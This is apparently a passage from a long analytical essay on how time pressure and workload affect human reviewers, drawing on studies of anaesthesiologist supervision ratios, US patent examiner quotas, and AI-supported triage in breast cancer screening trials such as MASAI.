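| Rooms | Share of the doctor's time needed over the day | Chance of overlap at a random moment | Chance of overlap among the first starts |
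|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.0% | 56% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.8% | 96% |
| 4 | 40% | 5.2% | 100% |

With four rooms, the visits fit only if the patients are ready at exactly 7:00, 7:20, 7:40 and 8:00. The queueing formula given earlier assumes random arrivals, so it would badly underestimate the waits on a morning when several patients are ready at once. It would do the same for a robotaxi fleet in which one event stops many cars together.

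### A year of operating-room records

Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, looked for these overlaps in 15,656 records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They marked the minutes when an anaesthesiologist ought to be with the patient. For a general anaesthetic, these were the minutes from the patient's arrival in the room until three minutes after the breathing tube was placed, and the three minutes after it was removed. They also counted periods of prolonged low oxygen or very low blood pressure. They then calculated on how many days the hospital would have had too few anaesthesiologists for at least five minutes.

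With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, that would have happened on 35% of days, and with one for every three, on 99%. Epstein and Dexter did not go beyond three rooms, but one for every four would leave even fewer anaesthesiologists, so the hospital would have been short on at least as many days. Medicare's limit therefore permits a ratio at which, on almost every day, someone at this hospital would have had to wait or go unsupervised.

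Emergencies accounted for only about 15% of the critical minutes, and on at least 96% of days the peak came at or before 8 a.m. Starting the first case in each room took an average of 22.2 minutes of the specialist's time. If four patients enter their rooms at 7:30 and no colleague can help, the fourth waits more than an hour.

The shortage is therefore partly due to scheduling. When Epstein and Dexter left out the critical periods up to 8 a.m., roughly the effect of staggered starts or extra early staff, the one-to-three ratio fell short on only 14% of days. That figure assumes staff take no breaks. When the researchers counted the people needed to cover lunches and rests, it rose to 62%, while the one-to-two ratio still fell short on only 2% of days.

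A few spare anaesthesiologists also make a large difference. In their 2024 review, *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed*, Dexter, Epstein and Sarah Titler report that 14 anaesthesiologists, two more than one for every two rooms, could cover every critical event in a 24-room suite on more than 90% of days. They also found that tasks such as assessing patients before surgery and relieving colleagues for breaks occupy staff far more often than urgent events do. They conclude that AI and monitoring aimed at making care during operations safer have little or no potential to raise productivity.

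All these figures generously assume that any free anaesthesiologist can step into any room. Sharing 12 anaesthesiologists among 24 rooms works much better than giving each one two rooms and no help. In an earlier French simulation by Xavier Paoletti and Jean Marty, which Epstein and Dexter set out to test, the risk of a shortage ranged from 14% to 87% with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms. The risk was lower in larger suites and higher where operations were short.

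Abouleish and Stead objected that Epstein and Dexter had called overlaps "lapses". The records did not show what the anaesthesiologists did, and a team may hold a case until the doctor is free. Officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) added in a letter that a late induction is an inconvenience, whereas a missed emergency is dangerous. These are fair criticisms of the word "lapses", and Epstein and Dexter do treat delay as one likely consequence. *Inflexible Staffing Structure Potential Reduced Revenue*, from the American Association of Nurse Anesthetists (AANA), nevertheless uses the figures to tell hospitals that anaesthesiologists "did not meet" the Medicare rules 35% of the time at one-to-two and 99% at one-to-three, which the study could not have shown.

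Still, everyone in the hospital can see when a case is held for the anaesthesiologist, because administrators track late starts. Starting without the anaesthesiologist has no visible consequences on most days. Several colleagues told Epstein and Dexter that the supervisor didn't need to attend induction in simple cases with an experienced nurse anaesthetist, provided the supervisor was immediately available. The ASA's officers replied that this was hearsay and did not reflect the American standard of care. They may be right, but the anaesthesiologist, who has a reason to skip induction, is also the only person required to record in the patient's notes that they were present.

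Under the ratio, each patient still has a named specialist who has examined them, is physically present and has no other job to do at the time. These are much better conditions for oversight than those of the reviewer with 10.8 seconds. But the ratio cannot guarantee that the specialist is free when a patient needs them, and a healthy patient counts the same as a very sick one. A colleague who steps in is qualified but may know little about the case. Epstein and Dexter warn that such a substitution may mean worse care for complex patients.

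### Complications and the number of rooms

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, examined whether patients do worse when their anaesthesiologist covers more rooms. They started from 866,453 adults who had major inpatient surgery other than heart surgery at 23 US hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. For each operation, they used the anaesthesiologist's sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the time-weighted average number of operations that anaesthesiologist was covering. An anaesthesiologist who covers four rooms for the first hour of a three-hour operation and two for the rest has an average of 2.7.

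The researchers then matched patients by health, operation and hospital, which left 578,815 people in four groups. In one group, of 48,555 patients, the anaesthesiologist covered one operation. The researchers mainly compared the other three groups. The outcome was death within 30 days or a major complication involving the heart, lungs, digestive system, urinary system, bleeding or infection.

| Average operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication | Absolute increase | Relative increase |
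|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | – | – |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 0.19 points | 4% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 0.69 points | 14% |

There was one more death or major complication for every 145 patients in the highest group, and one more for about every 530 in the middle group. The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.21). The second is less certain (1.04, interval 1.01 to 1.08). 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* also directly compares the two busier groups, reporting an odds ratio of 1.10 (interval 1.04 to 1.16).

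If overlaps cause the harm, the increase would be larger in the highest group, as it was, because overlaps grow faster than the workload. But Burns and colleagues measured an average, which does not show the overlaps. An anaesthesiologist with two rooms all morning has the same average as one with three rooms for the first half and one for the second.

Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that addressing the differences in care behind these results could reduce adverse events for "hundreds of thousands of patients". That seems too high, at least for a single year. Even if overlap caused the whole increase in the highest group, that group would need about 29 million patients to account for 200,000 extra events. In the study, the two increases amount to about 870 more patients who died or had a major complication.

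Hospitals didn't assign the ratios at random and may choose them according to how difficult the cases are. If a hospital gives the anaesthesiologist with the sickest patient fewer rooms, and the records don't fully capture how sick that patient is, the study will underestimate the harm from overlap. The study could also overestimate the harm, because on days when anaesthesiologists cover four rooms, nurses and surgeons may be overstretched too, which could account for some of the extra complications.

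The study also excluded operations in which the anaesthesiologist worked without an assistant, so it doesn't show whether supervising is safer or riskier than working alone. It left out rooms where residents did a quarter or more of the work. Because the outcome combines deaths with complications, the 14% does not mean that 14% more patients died.

Kheterpal said that covering four rooms is possible, but that hospitals should reserve it for situations they think are safe and that other researchers need to replicate the finding. A more recent study examined long hours instead of overlapping operations. ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) reports that when a case began after the anaesthesiologist had worked for at least 16 hours without a break between shifts, the combined outcome was not significantly different but more patients died in hospital.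 This is not direct evidence about ratios, but it shows that a combined outcome can miss a difference in deaths.

### Nurse anaesthetists without an anaesthesiologist

There is surprisingly weak evidence that patients do worse with no anaesthesiologist than with one supervising several operations at once. Since 2001, state governors have been able to opt out of Medicare's requirement that a doctor supervise nurse anaesthetists, and 14 had done so by 2005. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, analysed 481,440 hospital stays from 1999 to 2005 and found no increase in deaths or complications after states opted out. AANA, the nurse anaesthetists' association, paid for the study.

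Opting out was a poor test of removing supervision because it changed staffing so little. The share of operations with a nurse anaesthetist and no anaesthesiologist rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in states that opted out, and by about as much, from 7.0% to 12.0%, in states that did not. Hospitals in states that opted out could keep their supervisors, and many presumably did.

Dulisse and Cromwell also compared nurse anaesthetists and anaesthesiologists working alone. In states that had not opted out, the odds of death were about 10% lower with a nurse anaesthetist. This is probably because anaesthesiologists had sicker patients, since a doctor's extra training is unlikely to make patients more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for the fact that anaesthesiologists' operations were more complex on average, but the Medicare files lacked the standard score for a patient's physical condition before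 surgery. Without that score, it is also difficult to conclude that the two are equally safe.

The professional associations draw opposite conclusions. Alexander Hannenberg, then president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), argued in *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider* (Becker's ASC) that the billing code behind the study overstates how often nurse anaesthetists work independently. The ASA's *Be the Solution* (2022) cites an estimate that an anaesthesiologist's presence prevents 6.9 deaths per 1,000 cases with a complication. In a 2020 letter to the government, the nurse anaesthetists' association, AANA, cites a 2016 study that found no measurable effect of practice restrictions on anaesthesia complications. *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally*, a systematic review, found only five relevant studies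 of anaesthesia, with conflicting results.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Burns and colleagues, who compared busier anaesthesiologists with less busy ones. A nurse anaesthetist who works alone usually has simpler cases and knows that no anaesthesiologist is coming. One who works in a team may have a harder case and be relying on an anaesthesiologist who is busy in another room. An overloaded supervisor could therefore be more dangerous than the number of rooms suggests, although neither study tested this.

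Where Medicare still requires supervision, a surgeon can supervise instead of an anaesthesiologist, although Dulisse and Cromwell note that surgeons now largely defer to the anaesthetist during the operation. Such a surgeon is close to a nominal reviewer, formally responsible for a colleague's decisions while busy operating. Dulisse and Cromwell wanted Medicare to drop the requirement everywhere, partly to free surgeons from legal responsibility for anaesthesia that someone else provides.

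## Patent examination: less time per case with each promotion

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gives each examiner a set number of hours per application and cuts that number with every promotion, while the applications stay much the same. This makes the effects of seniority and time easier to tell apart. Studies of operating rooms can't separate them, because an anaesthesiologist covering four rooms is the most senior person on the team and also has the least time for each patient.

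A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for up to 20 years. To decide whether an invention qualifies, an examiner searches for *prior art*, the earlier patents and publications that might show it isn't new. A single document that describes the whole invention is enough to reject it. If the examiner finds none, they may still be able to reject the invention as obvious, but they have to find documents that cover parts of it and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. These rejections usually take the longest.

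The law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse. If a hurried examiner misses the relevant prior art, the applicant gets the patent, so time pressure should mostly produce wrong approvals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025) that 8,944 examiners handled about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024. The office granted about 365,000 patents that year.

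### How the quota works

The USPTO sets a standard time for each technology and divides it by a factor that depends on the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS):

hours per application = standard hours ÷ grade factor

USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) gives the seniority factor as 0.7 at GS-7, 1 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. The factor rises with grade because more expert examiners are expected to produce more. Faile's *Examination Time and the Production System* lists 16.6 hours of examination time for fishing lures and 27.7 for satellite communication.

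Each promotion cut a patent examiner's time per application by between 7% and 13% during the period studied in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017). For a patent application in AI, examiners had 45.1 hours at GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they had 19.7 and 10.2. The hours had to cover reading the application, searching, writing the decision and answering the applicant's arguments. Apart from an extra two hours per application in 2010, the allotments had hardly changed since 1976.

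Promotion also reduced supervision, but only from GS-13 upward. At that grade, examiners could earn "partial signatory authority", the right to issue the first decision on an application alone. Until they earned it, a more senior examiner had to approve all their decisions. At GS-14, they could sign everything. The most senior examiners therefore had the least supervision as well as the least time per case.

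### The same examiner before and after promotion

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.16 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. They modelled the chance of a grant as the sum of an examiner effect, a year effect and a grade effect. The examiner effect accounts for each examiner's usual leniency, so the grade effect comes from changes in the same examiner's decisions over a career. A second version adds years of experience.

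| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after separating out experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the sample, so even the smaller estimate is substantial.

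The cuts in examiners' time at promotion are better evidence about the effect of time than a comparison of busy and idle reviewers. People may be busy because managers trust them, because colleagues are away or because the cases are unusual, and any of these could change the results. Burns and colleagues faced this problem in studying anaesthesiologists, since hospitals may choose staffing ratios to suit their patients. At the patent office, a published schedule sets the size of each cut in advance, and the examiner is the same person before and after it. The schedule also provides six separate cuts to examine.

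The examiners seem to have searched less as their time shrank. On average, they supplied 54.6% of the prior art listed on a granted patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5.1 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, but by only 2.0 points after separating out the effect of experience. Frakes and Wasserman call this a crude measure of effort, and it covers only granted applications. The evidence on obviousness is firmer. Obviousness rejections averaged 45.4% of all rejections, and this share fell by 5.0 points, or 4.6 after separating out experience.

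Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra patents were weaker using 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these inventions, 44% won approval from both offices. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7.0 percentage points less likely to win both approvals than those granted by GS-7 examiners. Since the extra patents are only a minority of those granted at GS-14, they must be much weaker than the rest to lower the average by that much. If they were one in five, their success rate abroad would have to be 35 points lower than that of the other GS-14 patents.

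That doesn't prove that the extra patents were invalid. An office that grants a larger share of the same applications will usually add weaker patents, even if they all meet the legal standard. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge this and claim only that the extra patents are more questionable than the typical one. Concluding that GS-14 examiners make more mistakes requires assuming, as Frakes and Wasserman do, that examiners with enough time generally decide correctly.

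### Other explanations

Senior examiners probably didn't receive much better applications than junior ones, because supervisors generally assigned applications at random within groups of eight to fifteen examiners during the study period. Former supervisors confirmed this in interviews. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two features that an examiner can't influence: whether the applicant had already filed abroad and whether it was a large organisation. Neither changed much with grade, apart from a small rise in large applicants at the lowest grades. The applications could still have differed in ways the records don't show.

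Another possibility is that experienced examiners get better at recognising inventions that deserve a patent. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had found that examiners with more years at the office granted more patents, but they studied applications from a single month and had no data on promotions. Frakes and Wasserman found that, at a given grade, grant rates rise by 7 to 8 percentage points in an examiner's first few years, then fall, and are back at their starting level after 14 years.

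The timing of the changes is also evidence against experience as the cause. From GS-12 upwards, the grant rate jumps at each promotion and eventually falls if the examiner stays at that grade. Examiners' grant rate is 8 percentage points higher when they are new to GS-14 than when they were new to GS-12, but by their ninth year at GS-14 it has dropped by more than 5 points. Higher pay can't easily explain the jumps either, because grant rates don't jump when examiners get raises within a grade.

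Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The grant rate also rises at the lower promotions, where the formal checks stay the same, but Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally check less. Their argument that a slacking examiner would have no special reason to drop obviousness rejections is unconvincing, because those rejections take the most work and a lazy examiner would probably drop them first. Their better argument is that, for lighter supervision to explain the results, supervisors would have to relax at the moment of promotion and then slowly become stricter again, which seems unlikely.

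Lighter checking may also account for part of the rise at the two promotions that bring signing authority. Before each one, the office checks a larger share of the candidate's work, so candidates may be unusually careful during the evaluation and relax afterwards. Time pressure is still the best explanation for the whole series of increases.

### Skill and time

A promoted reviewer may be more skilled but have less time for each case. Between GS-12 and GS-14 the quota rises by 35%, so an examiner has to work 35% faster to do the same review. An examiner who has become only 20% faster can do 89% of it, which is a worse review despite the greater skill. The eventual fall in grant rates within each grade suggests that examiners do catch up, but catching up can take years, and many have their time per case cut again before then.

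In Garicano's hierarchy model, specialists see only the problems that juniors can't solve. The patent office instead gave all examiners much the same mix of cases, so a difficult AI application could go to an examiner with 45 hours to review it or to one with 23. Any organisation that relies on senior people for final approval, as software companies do when senior engineers sign off AI-written code, should consider how much time those people have for each decision as well as their experience.

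Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner the GS-7 allotment would add about $130 million a year in salaries and lower the grant rate by 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. Under their smaller estimates, the reduction would be about 7 points, or 21,000 patents. They put the savings in litigation at $161 million or more, but that figure comes from a comparison that doesn't follow individual examiners and is less reliable than the main results.

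Courts can correct only a few of the mistakes, since fewer than 1% of the patents in the sample were ever litigated. A wrongly granted patent can force a competitor to pay for a licence or a legal defence, while the examiner usually faces no consequences. In a proposal published by The Hamilton Project (2023), Frakes and Wasserman recommended giving examiners more time, particularly those in the higher grades.

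### Quotas, checks and AI search since 2019

USPTO told the Senate Judiciary Committee that examiners with the smallest time allotments began receiving more time in October 2019 and that it planned further increases for October 2020. The standard time now ranges from about 19 to 35 hours, so a GS-14 examiner gets between 14 and 26 hours.

In October 2025 the office tightened the quota again. It raised the factor for GS-15, the highest grade, from 1.35 to 1.45, and the output needed for a satisfactory rating from 95% of the quota to 100%. Together, these changes require a GS-15 examiner to complete 13% more work per hour for the same rating. Examiners also get less extra time for repeated interviews with applicants and for reading the prior art that applicants submit.

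At the same time, the office reduced the independence that came with seniority. Supervisors must now check every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out, although they look only at the main claims and any others the examiner intends to allow. With a mid-range standard time, a GS-14 examiner handles about three applications a fortnight, so a supervisor with twelve such examiners would have three or four first decisions to check each working day. Half an hour on each would take nearly two hours a day and still be too short to repeat the examiner's search.

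Supervisors must also do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter, up from two. GAO had found in 2025 that the existing reviews probably overstated quality. Supervisors didn't have to choose the work at random and could leave some errors out of the evaluation, and an examiner could pass even if every piece of work reviewed contained an error. Nearly 50 examiners in GAO's focus groups said they put output before quality. The examiners also noted that the office paid bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality, according to Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025), a post on an advocacy blog.

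AI search could help examiners do more in each hour. In October 2025 the office announced a pilot, described in Seyfarth Shaw's *Modernizing the Machine*, in which applicants can get an AI-generated search report before an examiner starts work. A year later, Graham's *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (2026) quoted Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, as saying that AI agents could help shorten the review process to one year. If the tools find better prior art, examiners could write stronger rejections in the same time. But a poor search report might mislead them, as wrong AI suggestions have misled experienced readers of mammograms, and examiners with higher quotas may have to use any time saved to finish more applications.

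There is little evidence so far on how these changes have affected quality. By the office's own figures, 84% of patents met all four of the main legal requirements in fiscal year 2023, before the changes. GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, published in November 2026, reports that the backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, while the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. Examiners and others who know the work, some of whom have an interest in lower quotas, told GAO that higher quotas and reduced training could lower quality and drive people to leave.

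Frakes and Wasserman's study would now be difficult to repeat. The office raised quotas, cut training, added checks and expanded AI search at about the same time. It also uses software to match applications to examiners. Pairolero and de Grazia, cited in *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024), found that this effectively ended the nearly random assignment of applications, so senior examiners' higher grant rates could now reflect their receiving different applications from junior examiners.

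## Breast cancer screening: AI decides how many radiologists read each scan

In European breast screening, two radiologists have usually read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women tested having AI software score each scan, with two radiologists reading only the highest-scoring scans and one reading the rest. The trial is the best test of tiered review so far, because the researchers could find out later which women had cancer, including those whose scans only one radiologist had read.

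### Double reading

In double reading, two trained readers look at the same scan, generally without knowing each other's opinion. If they disagree, they discuss the case or a third reader decides. The programme then either tells the woman that her scan is clear or *recalls* her for more tests.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimate that one reader catches 75% of cancers and two catch 83%. A second reader also reduces *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, from 220 to 172 per 100,000 mammograms (relative risk 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.95). However, radiologists do twice the reading, and programmes recall about 443 more healthy women per 100,000. The accuracy studies used X-ray film, which most programmes have since replaced. A second reader helps more when readers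 are less experienced.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain double reading.

### How MASAI sorted the scans

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were supposed to read the scan without the marks before looking at them. The program flagged the riskiest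 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made the final decision on every scan.

The score separated the scans very well. These are the figures for the first 39,690 women with a score:

| AI score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
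| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, one radiologist would need 609 hours to read the scans with the lowest scores and would find six cancers, or about one every 100 hours. In the Commission's pooled studies, double reading found 8% more cancers than single reading. At that rate, a second reader would spend another 609 hours on these scans to find about half a cancer more.

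Radiologists could see the score as they read, and it was intended to influence them. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the researchers hoped that radiologists who knew the score would miss fewer cancers among high-risk women and recall fewer low-risk women needlessly. But when the software wrongly gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist has seen a score suggesting that cancer is unlikely.

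### More cancers with fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the screening results for the whole trial.

| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | – |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
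| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |

In MASAI, radiologists using the software did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, a 29% increase, with seven more false positives. The software reduced second readings, but it also marked suspicious spots and gave radiologists risk scores for the scans. Most of the extra cancers were probably found because of the marks and scores, since removing a second reader can hardly help anyone see a tumour. An organisation that used AI only to decide how many people review each case should not expect the same increase.

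Radiologists also often overruled the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. If they had followed that instruction, they would have recalled several hundred more women.

Most of the extra tumours were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be chance. If it is real, screening with AI is worse at finding these cancers, and the overall detection rate does not show it.

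### Why interval cancers are the test

The number of cancers found at screening can't show whether it is safe for only one radiologist to read the lower-risk scans, because any cancer that radiologist misses isn't counted. The total can also hold steady or rise while detection worsens among these scans, if it improves enough among the high-risk ones.

Interval cancers avoid this problem because they are diagnosed and recorded in the same way whatever score the software gave the scan and however many people read it. A woman with a clear result later finds a lump and goes to a doctor, a laboratory confirms the cancer, and the result goes into a registry. The researchers therefore made interval cancers the main outcome of the trial.

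The researchers also decided in advance on a *non-inferiority margin*, the amount by which the AI group could do worse and still be acceptable. The margin was 20% more interval cancers than with double reading. To pass, the whole confidence interval for the ratio had to lie below 1.20, not just the estimate.

It passed narrowly. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 in the control group (1.42 to 2.15). The ratio was 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening most likely does slightly better, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in the interval cancer rate to an 18% rise. An 18% rise would mean about 17 more women with an interval cancer in a group of this size.

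The 20% margin was also generous. By the Commission's estimate, going from two readers to one raises interval cancers by about 28% (1 divided by 0.78). The trial could therefore have met its margin even if the AI group had lost most of the benefit of a second reader. The estimate of 0.88 is more reassuring than the trial meeting its margin.

Gommers and colleagues also report that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for double reading. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds (about 82 against 93). Some of the other 65 would presumably have turned up in the control group at the next round. Others may be cancers that would never have harmed anyone, in which case finding them did not help the women. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers,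 the type most likely to be harmless, than the control group, but it had more low-grade invasive ones (100 against 67).

These figures cover the whole AI group, so they don't show whether the low-scoring scans did worse with one reader than they would have with two. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the same software on the control group's scans. The team will then be able to compare one reader with two at the same score. It is also re-examining the scans of women with interval cancers to see which tumours were visible. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, so most are not simple oversights.

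### National programmes

Denmark's capital region started using AI this way before the Swedish results came in. Vejborg (2026) describes the workflow. The software is the first reader for low-risk scans and one radiologist is the second. If they disagree, the scan goes to a consensus list, and a radiologist always makes the decision. Two radiologists read all other scans. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* compares about 60,000 women screened before the change with 58,000 screened after it. Radiologists' workload fell by 33.5%, the share of women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it comes from routine screening, and its results are in the same direction as MASAI's.

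Official advice is more cautious. As of July 2026, the European Commission guidelines suggest AI support for double reading and advise against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader, though they rate the certainty of the evidence for both as very low. They have no separate recommendation on mixing single and double reading, as MASAI did. Ten Italian medical societies recommend using AI to decide which scans get one reader and which get two, but not to replace the second radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

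England began a much larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it covers nearly 700,000 women over three years and costs £10 million. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

AI can also flag cases for further review after people have cleared them. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software picked out women who had a high risk of cancer even though their mammograms had looked normal. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. The time radiologists save on the lowest-scoring scans could go to women like these.

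### Scans that no radiologist reads

If radiologists find one cancer in 5,000 low-risk scans, they may not need to read those scans. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial, AITIC, that tested this by applying two strategies in parallel to the scans of 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the software declared low-risk scans normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

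The second strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But it recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%), so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. Leaving scans unread can't by itself increase recalls, so the increase must come from the scans that radiologists did read, where they could see the software's advice.

No woman in the trial depended on the software alone, because every scan also had ordinary double reading. This made the trial safe to run. But if the software missed a cancer that the ordinary readers found, the woman was treated, so interval cancers can't show what would have happened if nobody had read her scan.

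MASAI's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off between reading fewer scans and missing cancers. If nobody had read the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have done about a third of the readings they did in the AI group, and the programme would have missed at most six of the 244 cancers it found. It would still have found at least 35 more than double reading did in a control group of the same size. However, the women whose cancers were missed would not be the same women who benefited from the extra detections.

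Software that judges only the image also can't take account of symptoms a woman reports, such as a lump. Such symptoms were the reason for 114 of the 440 recalls among scans that went to a single radiologist. A programme that clears scans automatically therefore needs another way to identify women with symptoms.

Support for reducing human reading further is strongest in Germany, where the PRAIM study examined AI in routine screening. The epidemiologist Alexander Katalinic told AuntMinnieEurope that PRAIM and MASAI justify giving up human double reading when AI is used. He also cited simulations in which leaving normal images unread cut the workload by up to 57%.

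The main obstacle to letting AI read scans alone is legal. In MASAI and in Copenhagen, a radiologist reads each scan and takes responsibility for the result. Lång and colleagues call this a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, and contrast it with the legal uncertainty of AI as a standalone reader. The EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection requires a qualified practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical X-ray, including for evaluating the outcome. It appears to make a practitioner responsible even for a scan that only software had evaluated, which comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone. A patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer, since the EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But she would have to show that the product was defective, and a single missed cancer may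 not prove that, because every reader misses some.

It would make more sense to hold the screening programme responsible for these scans than the individual radiologist, who has no control over a scan that never reaches the worklist. The programme's managers choose the software and the score below which nobody reads a scan, and they can change both.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The rule makes sense if experienced readers are better at noticing when the software is wrong, and there is some evidence that they are.

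In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the scans correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

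Experience helped considerably, contrary to the World Economic Forum essay's claim that experts are as susceptible as novices, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these scans wrong. The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect, because choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman. It may understate the danger in another, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave attentive readers a chance to become suspicious. They might not become suspicious of a good AI system, because it makes so few mistakes.

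In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked where 12 radiologists looked as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists distinguished cancers from normal scans more accurately in about the same time. They also looked at a smaller part of the breast and spent more time on the areas that contained tumours. This is efficient when the software marks the right place, but when it marks nothing, the reader is in the same position as the hurried cervical screeners who stopped glancing outside their 22 fields.

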